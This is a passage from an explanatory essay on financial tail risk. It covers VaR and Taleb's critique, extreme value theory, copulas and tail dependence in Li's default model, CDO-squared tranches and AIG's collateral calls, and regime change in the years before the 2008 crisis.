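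Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and the best-known critic of VaR, quantifies the same kind of inference in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). He uses the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, after which at least two partners spoke of a "10 sigma" event. Taleb argues that such an event should also be treated as a test of the model that calls it so improbable. A loss of 10 standard deviations has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under a normal distribution and 2 × 10⁻⁴ under a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially favours the normal distribution by a billion to one should, after seeing the loss, favour the Student's t by nearly 30 billion to one. The calculation rules out the stated model but doesn't identify what was wrong with it, because a normal distribution with a much larger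 standard deviation would also have fitted the loss better.

### Estimating the tail from a few large losses

Extreme value theory is the statistics of events at least as extreme as any in the data. Its central theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent variables tend towards a normal distribution. If the largest of many independent losses, suitably rescaled, tends towards any distribution, that distribution must belong to a single family with a shape parameter ξ. This parameter is positive for a fat tail, where it equals 1/α, and zero for the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions.

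One way to use the theorem is to fit the family to the worst day of each year. *Maxima and Worst Cases* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) gives the example of an analyst doing this on the evening of Friday 16 October 1987, after the S&P 500 index of US shares has fallen 5.25% that day. From 6,985 daily returns going back to 1960, the analyst takes the largest loss in each of 28 years. The estimate of ξ is 0.33 (a tail index of 3), with a standard error of 0.21. Under the fitted model, there is a 2.7% chance that next year's worst day will set a new record, and a fall of 6.83% is expected once in 40 years.

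On the following Monday the index fell 20.5% (Chandrashekaran, 1998, *October's Market Demons*). Under the fitted model, a fall that large should occur about once in a thousand years, but the standard error of ξ matters more than this estimate. If ξ is one standard error higher and the other parameters stay the same, the average wait drops to about 165 years. If ξ is one standard error lower, it rises to about 145,000 years. An analyst with 28 years of clean data on the world's most closely watched share index could not have distinguished between these possibilities.

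Keeping only one day a year throws away a lot of information, so most analysts now use the peaks-over-threshold method. It keeps every loss above some high threshold u. A second theorem shows that for most common distributions the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has the same shape parameter ξ and a scale β. If N of the n losses are above u, then for any x above u

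P(L > x) ≈ (N/n) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)

The standard demonstration uses Danish fire insurance claims, which McNeil (1997) analysed in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*. The data contain 2,167 claims of more than 1 million kroner from 1980 to 1990, the largest for 263 million. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, set the threshold at 10 million, which leaves 109 claims for estimating the tail. They estimate ξ at 0.50 and β at 6.98. Solving the formula for a probability of 1% gives a 99% quantile, the equivalent of VaR, of 27.3 million, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.3 to 33.1 million. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond that quantile, is 58.2 million, but this estimate is much less precise. Its interval runs from 41.6 to 154.7 million, a factor of almost four.

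The Hill estimator estimates the tail index, α, directly. The analyst takes the k largest losses, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of the ratios. That average estimates 1/α. Suppose the five largest losses are $20 million, $15 million, $13 million, $12 million and $11 million, and the sixth is $10 million. The average logarithm is 0.328, so the estimated index is 3.05. If the largest loss were $40 million instead, the estimate would be 2.1.

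Using more losses (a larger k) makes the estimate more precise, because its standard error is roughly α/√k. But a larger k also takes in ordinary days, to which the power law does not apply. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) describes the choice of k as one between high variance and bias. Analysts often plot the estimate against k and look for a stretch where it is stable, as *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) explains. Even with 100 tail observations and an estimate of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the index is about 2.4 to 3.6. A loss of ten times the 1% VaR would be expected about once in 100 years at the low end of that interval and once in 1,600 years at the high end. If the power law holds only in the worst 1% of days, collecting 100 tail observations takes 40 years.

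Banks typically have much less data. Danielsson and Zhou drew ten million artificial samples from Student's t distributions whose true VaR they knew, and estimated the 1% VaR of each sample by historical simulation. With a tail index of 3 and 300 days of data, 99% of the estimates lay between 65% and 216% of the true figure. With ten years of data, the range was 84% to 123%. The errors are lopsided, so the standard error is a poor guide to how far off an estimate can be. Danielsson and Zhou would hesitate to base important decisions on forecasts from 500 days of data or fewer. Their test conditions were also ideal, because every artificial day came from the same distribution and was independent of the others.

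### When an average or a variance does not exist

A power law with an index of 1 or less has no finite mean, and one with an index of 2 or less has no finite variance. In both cases, larger losses don't become rare fast enough to offset their size, so the sum that defines the mean or variance grows without limit.

The true mean can be infinite without any visible sign, because every sample still has a finite average. That average tends to climb as data accumulate, jumping whenever a new largest loss arrives. Real losses are finite, since a bank can lose only what it has, but the upper limit then largely determines the average. If losses start at $1 million and have a tail index of 0.5, the average is $19 million when losses are capped at $100 million and $199 million when they are capped at $10 billion.

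Expected shortfall can be hard to estimate even when the tail index, α, is above 1 and the mean is finite. Far out in a fat tail, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the VaR at the same confidence level, as Danielsson and Zhou show. The multiplier is 1.33 for an index of 4, 2 for an index of 2, and 11 for an index of 1.1. When the index is near 1, a small error in it therefore changes the expected shortfall greatly. At an index of 2 or less, the usual formula for the standard error of an expected shortfall estimate is invalid because it assumes a finite variance.

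It can be hard to tell from data whether a distribution's variance is finite, which requires an index above 2. The Danish estimate of ξ corresponds to an index of 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to more than 4, so it is unclear whether fire losses have a finite variance. Weron (2001), in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, simulated samples from distributions with a true index just under 2 and found that the Hill estimator tended to be too high, even in samples of a million. An estimate above 2 therefore does not prove that the variance is finite. With an index of 3 or 4, as for shares, the mean and variance are both finite, and the disputes about bank VaR are mostly about this milder case.

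### Taleb, Jorion and the use of tail probabilities

In *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), a reply to Jorion, Taleb wrote that the two agreed on many core points. But Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to stop using it.

Taleb starts from the premise that nobody can measure the probability of infrequent events, meaning those beyond two standard deviations, and that the error in a VaR figure can exceed the risk it is meant to measure. Jorion had already argued in *Risk2* (1996) that a bank can calculate and reduce estimation error. If returns are normal, for example, a 1% VaR read off 250 sorted days has a standard error of about 10%, while one computed from the standard deviation has a standard error of 4.5%. But the extra precision comes entirely from assuming normality, which Taleb disputes.

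Taleb seems to put the limit of what can be estimated in the wrong place. Under a normal distribution, a two-standard-deviation loss occurs once in 44 days, so a bank sees several a year and can check its forecasts against them. Before the crisis, the simple GARCH models described earlier came close to their 1% target. Taleb's argument is much stronger for a loss that should occur once in 5,000 years. Extreme-value statisticians can estimate the risk of losses between these two, but their estimates come with intervals like the one for Danish fires, and a user who drops the interval discards most of what they found.

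They also disagreed about volatility. Jorion held that a bank can estimate daily volatility far more precisely than the average daily return. Taleb answered that volatility is itself too unstable to forecast, and that GARCH-type models had failed in many dealing rooms. The record of the five US banks partly supports both views. Updating volatility daily improved most of the banks' forecasts but still left too many exceedances during the crisis.

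A deeper premise is that crises do not repeat, because people adapt to the last one. When shares crashed in 1987, bonds rallied sharply. Traders who counted on the same rally in the smaller crash of 1989 lost money, including, by his own admission, Taleb. On this view, fattening a model's tails after each disaster only prepares the bank for a repeat of that disaster. Extreme value theory does not solve this problem, since its theorems assume that future losses come from the same process as past ones. By 2009 Jorion had moved closer to this view. He attributed the failures of 2008 largely to "unknown unknowns" such as sudden bans on short-selling, and wrote that contagion between institutions turns measurable risk into uncertainty that nobody can measure.

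But Taleb went further and conjectured that nothing predictable can be truly harmful, which the housing crash contradicts. Jorion cites Gunter Löffler's finding that standard time-series models of US house prices would have forecast a range that included the actual fall.

The remaining disagreement is about how people use a VaR figure. Taleb expected bankers to use VaR to excuse their losses as unforeseeable, and he expected it to encourage untrained people to take risks they did not understand. He preferred a list of statements such as "if these two securities reach these prices, we lose $150,000", with no probabilities attached. He also favoured simple checks on borrowing, since a firm with leverage of ten to one fails after a 10% fall in the value of its assets, whatever the distribution. Jorion also called for more scenario analysis after the crisis. But scenarios still require some judgement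 of probability, because someone has to decide which ones are worth acting on. At UBS, staff rejected the harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

### How much of 2008 fat tails explain

Three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used historical simulation, which does not assume that returns follow a bell curve, so that assumption cannot explain those three banks' many exceedances.

The normality assumption would not have explained much even at a bank that used it. If returns follow Student's t with an index of 3 or 4, a bank that assumes normality but estimates the standard deviation correctly will have losses above its 1% VaR on 1.4% or 1.5% of days. The five banks' rates in the crisis were between 2.7% and 10%. At the 95% level, which Bear Stearns used, the same mistake reduces the number of exceedances. With an index of 3, the exceedance rate would be 3.3% instead of 5%, because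 a fat-tailed distribution with the same variance has more very large losses but fewer moderately large ones. Yet Bear Stearns had twice the expected number of exceedances in 2007.

Outdated volatility estimates raise the exceedance rate far more at these thresholds. If returns are normally distributed and volatility rises 21% above the bank's estimate, the exceedance rate goes from 1% to 2.7%. If volatility rises 82% above the estimate, the rate goes to 10%. The actual increases in volatility were larger, because the banks' VaRs had been too high to begin with. Jorion finds that the daily volatility of the S&P 500 averaged just 0.7% from 2004 to 2006, and that a one-year moving average, typical of historical simulation, lagged behind a faster measure from mid-2007.

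Fat tails matter more for the size of the losses than for their number. Historical simulation cannot produce a loss on today's portfolio larger than the worst day in its window would cause, and a three-year window has only about a 6% chance of containing a once-in-50-years day. Haldane compared earlier crashes with UK share returns from 1998 to 2007. By that standard, the two worst months of the South Sea Bubble's collapse in 1720 would have been events of 12.7 and 6.9 standard deviations, and the crash of October 1987 an event of 6.5. He also reports that kurtosis, a common measure of tail fatness, is 16 times higher for UK shares over the full record than over that decade. This is weaker evidence, because if the tail index is 4 or less, the true kurtosis is infinite and the sample figure tends to rise as the record gets longer.

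The two errors multiplied at Bank 2, the worst of the five banks. Its largest loss exceeded its VaR by 38 times its average VaR. That VaR was only 8%, or about a twelfth, of the loss the bank actually exceeded on 1% of crisis days, so the largest loss was about three times the true 1% threshold. A loss that size should occur about once in 11 years if the tail index is 3, and once in 2.7 billion years under a normal distribution. A fat-tailed model would therefore have made the factor of three unremarkable, but the remaining factor of about twelve came from a VaR that was far too low. The two errors can't be separated this way for UBS's super-senior tranches, because there were no large losses before the crisis from which to estimate a tail.

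## Tail dependence: why losses that looked separate came together

Fat tails describe the losses on one position or one portfolio, but the safety of the senior slice in the earlier example of 100 loans depended on whether the loans defaulted together. Real loans fall somewhere between defaulting independently and defaulting all at once. The standard model represented where they fall with a single number, the correlation between borrowers.

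### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, averaged over all outcomes, most of which are ordinary. Two pairs of variables can therefore have the same correlation and the same individual distributions but differ in how often both variables are extreme at once.

Donnelly and Embrechts show this with a simulation. They drew 5,000 points from each of two joint distributions that differed only in the rule joining the two variables. In both, each variable on its own followed a standard normal distribution, and the correlation was about 0.7. Both variables exceeded 2 at 43 points in one sample and 70 in the other. Both exceeded 3 at one point in the first sample and five in the second. The exact probabilities give averages of about 1.2 and 4 for that last comparison, so the gap is real, even though counts this small depend heavily on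 chance. An analyst who knew only the correlation and the individual distributions could not have told the two samples apart.

Two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent. Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, shows an uncorrelated pair whose extreme values cluster in the corners of the plot.

Two positions can have a higher VaR when their correlation is lower. *An Introduction to Copulas* (Haugh, 2016) lists as a common fallacy the belief that VaR must be highest when correlation is highest. Take the two bonds discussed earlier, each with a 0.7% chance of default. If they always default together, the chance of any loss is 0.7%, so the pair's 99% VaR is zero. If they default independently, the VaR is 100. A bank that sets every correlation to 1 therefore may not find its worst case.

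### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

A copula describes how losses depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. To find it, we convert each loss into a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of a smaller loss. A loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days has a rank of 0.99, whether it is $1 million or $1 billion. The copula is the joint distribution of these ranks, so it shows whether high ranks occur together but not how large the losses are.

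Sklar's theorem, from 1959, says that every joint distribution F with individual distributions F₁, …, F_d can be written as

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

for some copula C. It also works in reverse, since any copula combined with any set of individual distributions gives a valid joint distribution. A risk manager can thus give every position a properly fat tail and still choose a copula under which the positions almost never have their worst days together.

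If two variables are independent, their copula is C(u, v) = uv, and the chance that both are in their worst 1% is 0.01%. If they are perfectly dependent, the copula is min(u, v), and the chance is 1%. The Gaussian copula lies between the two. It comes from converting each variable in a joint normal distribution to its rank, and the correlations determine it completely. The t copula comes from the joint Student's t distribution in the same way, but has one more parameter, the degrees of freedom. The fewer the degrees of freedom, the more often extremes coincide. When there are many, the t copula is almost the same as the Gaussian.

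### The tail-dependence coefficient

The coefficient of tail dependence between two losses X and Y is

λ = lim P(Y > its q-quantile | X > its q-quantile), as q → 1

The tail dependence coefficient is the limiting probability that Y is extreme given that X is, as the threshold for "extreme" becomes stricter. It depends only on the copula, and for a Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1.

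To see why, suppose X and Y are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and X takes a large value h. Y then has a mean of ρh and a variance of 1 − ρ², so it must be h√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations above its mean to be as extreme as X. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.7 standard deviations when h is 3 and 3.5 when h is 6. The distance grows in proportion to h, so the probability that Y is as extreme as X falls towards zero as h increases.

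The t copula escapes this because of how its variables arise. Haugh's recipe for simulating them takes two correlated normal variables and divides both by the same random number. When the divisor happens to be small, both results are large. A very large X is therefore a sign that the divisor was small, in which case Y is also more spread out than usual, and the hurdle stops rising. In a market, the shared divisor behaves like a volatility that jumps for every asset on the same day. Pettere, Voronova and Zariņa (2018), in *Behaviour of multivariate tail dependence coefficients*, give the resulting formula, which they take from Demarta and McNeil:

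λ = 2T( −√(ν + 1) × √(1 − r) / √(1 + r) )

Here ν is the degrees of freedom, r is the correlation, and T is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and r = 0.5, the term in brackets is −1.29, T is 0.127, and λ is about 0.25. Even when r is zero, λ is 0.08.

The coefficient is a limit that no bank ever observes, but it matters in practice because the two copulas also differ at realistic thresholds. The table gives the chance that Y is having one of its worst days given that X is, with a correlation of 0.5.

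| Worst days | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 25% |

Two positions would both have a one-in-a-thousand-day loss on the same day about once in 74 years under the Gaussian copula and about once in 15 years under the t copula.

Choosing between the copulas from data on two positions is hard because joint extremes are even rarer than single ones. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, both positions would have one of their worst 1% of days at the same time on an average of 1.3 days under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 under the t copula. Even if the t copula is right and the days are independent, a bank has about a one-in-five chance of seeing at most one such day.

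### Evidence from market returns

Researchers can do better by studying many assets together and using the whole pattern of ranks. Mashal, Naldi and Zeevi, of Lehman Brothers and Columbia University, did this in *Extreme events and multi-name credit derivatives* (2003) for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using daily data from the end of 2000 to November 2002. Default models use the value of a company's assets, which nobody observes directly, so they studied estimates of asset values as well as share prices. The t copula fitted best with 12 degrees of freedom for the assets and 13 for the shares. They could reject any value outside the range 10 to 16 with 99% confidence, and the Gaussian copula with almost no chance of error.

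That is strong evidence against the Gaussian copula, and it was published four years before the crisis, but the tail dependence it implies is mild. With 12 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, λ is only about 0.06. The data also cover less than two years of daily returns for large companies, which are quite different from mortgage defaults.

Data on a single pair of companies leave more room for choice between copulas. Staudt fitted three copulas to the daily share returns of two large reinsurers from 1996 to 2008. Rank correlation, which measures association using only the order of the observations, was 0.25 in all three. The coefficient of tail dependence for large falls was zero under the Gaussian copula, 0.17 under the t copula and 0.35 under the Clayton copula, in which large falls tend to coincide but large rises do not.

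### Li's model and the single factor

The formula that journalists later blamed for the crisis came partly from life insurance. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek built what was in effect a Gaussian copula model of loan defaults between 1987 and 1991. His model covered one fixed period and did not include the timing of defaults within it. David X. Li, a bank modeller trained in actuarial science, wanted to include that timing. He had taught alongside an actuary who was studying annuities for married couples. Insurers usually priced these as if the spouses' deaths were independent, although one spouse's death was known to raise the other's risk of dying. The actuary and his colleagues joined the two lifetimes with a copula, which lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

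Li saw that a company's default could play the part of a death. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, defines a time until default for each borrower and joins those times with a copula:

P(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, T_d ≤ t_d) = C(F₁(t₁), …, F_d(t_d))

F₁(t₁) is the probability that the first borrower defaults by time t₁, which an analyst can infer from the price of its bonds. The equation works with any copula. Li used the Gaussian copula as an example, and Donnelly and Embrechts note that "the Li model" came to mean only the Gaussian version.

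Most users simplified it further by assuming that a single factor connects all the borrowers. Each borrower i has an asset value

Zᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

where Z is the state of the economy, εᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The borrower defaults if Zᵢ falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to give the right default probability, q. Every pair of borrowers has the same correlation, ρ. Once Z is known, the defaults are independent, and Haugh shows that each borrower's chance of default becomes

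q(Z) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(q) − √ρ Z) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a very large pool, individual luck averages out and the share of loans that default is almost exactly q(Z). All the remaining risk comes from Z.

The model was fast and needed only one correlation, and by the end of 2004 the three main rating agencies had added it to their tools.

### How often a fifth of the loans default

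Consider a very large pool of loans, each with a 5% chance of default and no recovery. A typical senior tranche starts to lose money when more than 20% of the pool has defaulted. With a correlation of 0.05, the default rate q(Z) exceeds 20% only if Z is below −3.69, which has a probability of 0.011%, or about one in 8,800.

If the correlation is 0.2 instead, Z only has to fall below −1.99, and the probability is 2.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.05 and the default rate doubles to 10%, the probability is 2.0%. The last two rows of the table use the original inputs with a t copula.

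| Copula | Default rate | Correlation | Chance that over 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.05 | 0.011% |
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| Gaussian | 10% | 0.20 | 12% |
| t, 12 degrees of freedom | 5% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5% | 0.05 | 4.7% |

Even if the copula is correct, a modest error in either input raises the risk to the senior tranche by a factor of about 200. Tail dependence can raise it as much. Even the mild tail dependence that Mashal and colleagues found in share returns raises the risk a hundredfold. The choice of copula matters less when the correlation is already high. At a correlation of 0.2, replacing the Gaussian copula with a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom raises the probability from 2.3% to about 6%.

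These errors are hard to tell apart afterwards. If a quarter of a pool defaults, the assumed default rate, the correlation, the copula or all three could have been wrong. The errors are also hard to notice beforehand, because a more correlated pool looks safer in most years. With a true default rate of 5%, the median share of loans that default is 4.6% at a correlation of 0.05 but only 3.3% at 0.2. A lender that estimated the default rate from a run of ordinary years would be more likely to underestimate it for the more correlated pool, which is the more dangerous one.

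Staudt's example of two reinsurers, each with a 3% chance of default, shows the same pattern. The chance that both default is 0.4% under the Gaussian copula and 1.0% under each of three copulas with strong tail dependence. The chance that neither defaults also rises, from 94.4% to 95.0%.

Taking the inputs from market prices did not solve the problem, because those prices could be badly wrong. Donnelly and Embrechts quote the mathematician L.C.G. Rogers, who complained that banks told their modellers to fit market prices, and that the models then reproduced the errors and made them look scientifically respectable.

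### CDOs made from other CDOs

Mezzanine tranches, which sit below the senior tranche, were hard to sell because they were too risky for many investors and not risky enough for hedge funds. Dealers therefore pooled 100 to 200 of them and cut the pool into new tranches, creating a security called a CDO-squared.

Small errors about the original loans become very large ones here. If many pools like the one above each have a 5% default rate and a correlation of 0.05, and the mezzanine slice of each bears the losses between 10% and 20% of the pool, the expected loss on each slice is about 0.7%. A designer combines these slices and sells the top 80% of the new pool as a senior tranche, which loses money only if the slices lose more than 20% on average. If the original pools are independent, the average loss stays close to 0.7% and the new tranche looks almost riskless. It would still look safe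 if the default rate doubled, because the expected loss on each slice would be about 15%, still below 20%.

If the same factor Z drives every pool, the slices all lose money at the same time and combining them provides no diversification. The new senior tranche then loses money whenever more than 12% of the underlying loans default. The probability of this is 1.3%, over a hundred times an ordinary senior tranche's chance of loss. If the default rate doubles, the probability rises to 27%. Real pools were all exposed to the same housing market, so they were not independent, though it was not the only factor driving their losses.

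Donnelly and Embrechts add that nobody can be sure even of the direction of an error in a mezzanine tranche. In their example of 125 bonds, a higher correlation always reduces the expected loss on the lowest tranche and raises it on the senior one. For the mezzanine tranche, it raises the expected loss when each bond has a 1% chance of default and reduces it when the chance is 4%. A CDO-squared holding 150 such tranches, each backed by 150 bonds, depends on 22,500 bonds, though some are probably duplicates. An investor who wanted to check it would have had to read some 22,500 pages of contracts. Donnelly and Embrechts doubt that anyone could value such a security with reasonable accuracy.

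### AIG and the losses that came before any default

By the end of 2007, the insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold protection against default on $527 billion of debt, mostly super-senior tranches. In its 2006 accounts, AIG had called the chance of having to pay out "remote, even in severe recessionary market scenarios". By March 2009 the US government had been keeping AIG out of bankruptcy for almost six months, yet AIG's regulator reported that month that the company had still suffered no losses from defaults on the super-senior CDO tranches it had insured.

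Many of the contracts were dangerous because they required AIG to hand over collateral if the insured securities fell in price or AIG's credit rating was cut. Donnelly and Embrechts give the amounts.

| What AIG insured | Amount insured, end of 2007 | Collateral posted by 30 September 2008 | Collateral as a share of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans held by mostly European banks | $379 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.1% |
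| Corporate debt | $70 billion | $0.9 billion | 1.3% |
| CDOs of mixed assets, many of them with subprime mortgages | $78 billion | $31.5 billion | 40% |

A separate part of AIG lent out its insurance companies' securities in return for cash. It put most of the cash into AAA-rated mortgage securities, which fell in value and became hard to sell. Between 12 and 30 September 2008, the borrowers demanded about $24 billion of their cash back. That month, rating agencies also cut AIG's credit rating, which triggered more than $20 billion of further collateral calls.

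AIG faced three large demands for cash in one month, from activities it had run separately, because all three stemmed from American mortgages. It needed an estimate of how much cash it would have to find if mortgage securities fell in price and lenders lost confidence in the company at the same time. A model of joint defaults, however good its copula, would not have provided this, and until 2007 AIG did not model the risk from its collateral agreements.

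### Did the formula kill Wall Street?

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) introduced Li's equation to the public as the formula that killed Wall Street. He argued that the equation had become so entrenched and profitable that people largely ignored warnings about its limits.

Donnelly and Embrechts think it preposterous to blame one man or one model, and they reject the idea that few people had seen the flaws. A proof that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence dates from 1960. In 1998 Embrechts co-wrote a report on the pitfalls of correlation, which he presented at a New York conference in March 1999. Li spoke to him there and said he wanted to apply copula ideas to CDOs. Embrechts is defending his own profession, but the published record supports him.

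Trading losses in May 2005 were an early warning about the Gaussian copula. Hedge funds had been selling protection on the lowest tranches of CDO indices, which paid well, and offsetting the risk by buying protection on mezzanine tranches. They used the copula to set the proportions. On 5 May the credit ratings of Ford and General Motors were cut. The prices of the mezzanine tranches moved in the opposite direction from what the model implied, so the hedges added to the losses. The *Wall Street Journal* discussed the model's limits in a front-page article.

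The flaws were public, which clears the mathematicians more than it clears the banks. In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) use interviews with people in the industry to explain why banks kept using the model. Eight of their interviews with modellers took place before the crisis, and five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth came closest to defending it, but he also said it lacked fat tails. Five people are a small sample, and the losses of 2005 may have influenced their views, but hindsight about 2008 could not have.

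Their most common complaint was that the model could not match market prices with a single correlation. Correlation is supposed to be a property of the loans, so it should be the same for every tranche of a CDO, but traders always had to enter a higher figure for the super-senior tranche than for the mezzanine ones. One interviewee's explanation was that the model might price a super-senior tranche to pay 0.03 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, but no investor would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.10.

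This adjustment weakens the simplest argument against the formula. When traders raised the correlation to fit the price of the top tranche, they also raised its estimated risk, so the copula's lack of tail dependence did not directly affect their valuations. That flaw probably did more harm where analysts used the model to estimate the chance of default itself, as the rating agencies did.

Banks kept the model for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. Traders wanted the expected profit on a ten-year deal to count towards this year's bonus, and accountants would allow that if the valuation came from the market's standard model. Risk managers used the same model to judge whether a position was hedged, so a trader with a better model would have appeared badly hedged and might have lost money for years before being proved right. The model also let traders at different banks negotiate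 a complicated deal by agreeing on a correlation. JP Morgan's modellers developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else had.

MacKenzie and Spears conclude that Salmon's argument needs qualifying but that the Gaussian copula "was implicated", which seems about right. The formula helped produce ratings that made senior tranches look safer than they were. But some of the biggest losers hardly used it on the positions that caused their losses. UBS relied on corporate bond yields instead, and Donnelly and Embrechts cite a finding that few firms used any valuation model for subprime super-seniors before the third quarter of 2007. AIG also paid far less collateral on corporate debt, which Li's model was designed for, than on CDOs exposed to mortgages. That comparison is rough, because the contracts had different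 terms and corporate borrowers had a milder crisis.

Donnelly and Embrechts believe that many firms would have avoided AAA-rated senior tranches if they had tested them with another copula. The arithmetic supports this, but a firm could also have found the danger by keeping the Gaussian copula and doubling the default rate. Few thought that necessary, because many in the industry believed that American house prices could only go up.

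## Regime change: when past data stop describing the present

A lender whose loans have defaulted at a rate of 5% for years may suddenly see 10% default. This could be bad luck, since even a steady process has bad years. But the borrowers or the economy may also have changed, in which case the old 5% is no longer a useful guide. Historical simulation, the Hill estimator and a fitted copula all assume no such change, since they treat past observations as draws from the same process that will produce the next one.

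### Stationarity

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date. For any days t₁ to tₖ and any shift of h days,

P(L(t₁) ≤ x₁, …, L(tₖ) ≤ xₖ) = P(L(t₁ + h) ≤ x₁, …, L(tₖ + h) ≤ xₖ)

These probabilities are for someone who knows nothing about recent events. For someone who does, risk can vary greatly from day to day even though the process is stationary. In the earlier GARCH example, a large loss raised the variance but left the rule governing it unchanged. Under that rule, the variance tends back towards 0.01 / (1 − 0.90 − 0.09) = 1, closing half the gap in about 69 trading days on average.

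A regime change is a change in the rule that generates the data, so whether an event counts as one depends on what the rule already includes. If a market switches between calm and turbulence with fixed probabilities, the whole process is stationary, and an analyst who has modelled both states should expect an occasional crisis. The same crisis is a regime change to an analyst who has modelled only the calm state.

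### Bad luck or a new process

If the explanation is bad luck, a bank should leave its estimates more or less alone, but if it is a regime change, the bank should discard much of its old data. It can take a long time to find out which has happened.

Suppose a risk manager puts the odds at 100 to 1 against a rise in the bank's exceedance rate from 1% to 3%. By Bayes' rule, each exceedance triples the odds that the rate has risen, and each day without one reduces them by about 2%. If the rate has risen to 3%, the odds will take about 525 trading days, on average, to reach 10 to 1 in favour. The three better-performing US banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study had crisis rates of around 3%, so a risk manager at one of them who started counting in June 2007 would have been confident of the rise by the summer of 2009. A rise to 10%, the rate at the worst of the banks, would have taken about ten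 weeks to establish.

Fat tails make a regime change harder to detect. One enormous loss is strong evidence of a change if the old distribution had thin tails, but much weaker evidence if it had fat ones. An analyst therefore needs to know the shape of the tail to recognise a regime change, but can't estimate that shape without knowing when the regime changed.

### The decade before the crisis

The years used to fit most pre-crisis models were unusually quiet. Haldane compared 1998–2007, which he called the Golden Decade, with British economic records from 1857 onward and financial market records from about 1700 onward. In the table, a normal distribution would have a kurtosis of zero.

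| Series | Standard deviation, 1998–2007 | Standard deviation, long run | Kurtosis, 1998–2007 | Kurtosis, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (%) | 0.6 | 2.7 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| Retail price inflation (%) | 0.9 | 5.9 | −0.3 | 3.0 |
| Earnings growth (%) | 0.5 | 6.4 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| Monthly change in share prices (%) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 62.3 |
| Monthly change in bond yields (basis points) | 18.5 | 18.4 | 3.1 | 32.2 |

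Haldane presents all of this as one small-sample problem, but the economic and financial series differ from their long-run records in different ways. GDP growth was more than four times as variable over the long run as in 1998–2007, and earnings growth about twelve times as variable. If annual GDP growth rates were independent and normally distributed with the long-run standard deviation, the probability of a decade that steady would be about one in 50,000. The true odds are less extreme because growth rates are not independent and Haldane chose the decade in hindsight, but the economy had probably changed.

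Share prices were as variable in the Golden Decade as over three centuries. Only the tails differed, by the factor of 16 mentioned earlier, and a regime change isn't needed to explain that difference. A ten-year window covers about 3% of the record, so it would usually miss the three worst months even if the process had never changed.

The long record isn't necessarily the right guide either. It includes two world wars, and a forecaster in 2007 could reasonably have thought that data from 1860 were of little use for predicting the next year. But the choice between the two periods made a large difference. The FSA required banks to simulate a stress of the kind expected once in 25 years. The worst GDP growth in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, while the average once-in-25-years figure over the whole record was −3.8%. Haldane also calculated 10% VaRs for large UK banks from their share prices.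 Adding the crisis months to the data raised the VaRs by almost 60% on average and more than doubled some of them.

The effect was greatest for insurance against crashes. A put option pays its holder if a share index falls below an agreed level, called the strike price. Haldane estimated that someone who priced puts in mid-2007 from Golden Decade returns would have undercharged by nearly 90% when the strike was 50% below the market, and by around 45% when it equalled the current price. The second figure is harder to understand, because the value of a put with a strike at the current price depends mainly on the standard deviation, which was the same in both periods. Haldane called the examples illustrative.

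### Disaster myopia

Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the probability of bad events that last happened long ago. Haldane traces it to two mental shortcuts. People judge an event less likely the longer ago it last happened, and once its probability seems to fall below some threshold, they treat it as zero. Drivers slow down after seeing an accident and speed up again as the memory fades. Haldane noticed that the crises of October 1987, August 1998 and 2007 came roughly ten years apart, and suggested that risk managers might take ten years to forget.

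A decade without a crisis justifies lowering the estimated chance of one, but only modestly. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that crises come, on average, once in ten years or once in fifty. The chance of one next year is then 5.7%. After ten years without a crisis, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the once-in-fifty-years rate at 69%, and the chance of a crisis next year falls by about a quarter, to 4.3%. A VaR model whose window contains only quiet years leaves out this remaining risk, because it estimates losses from those years alone.

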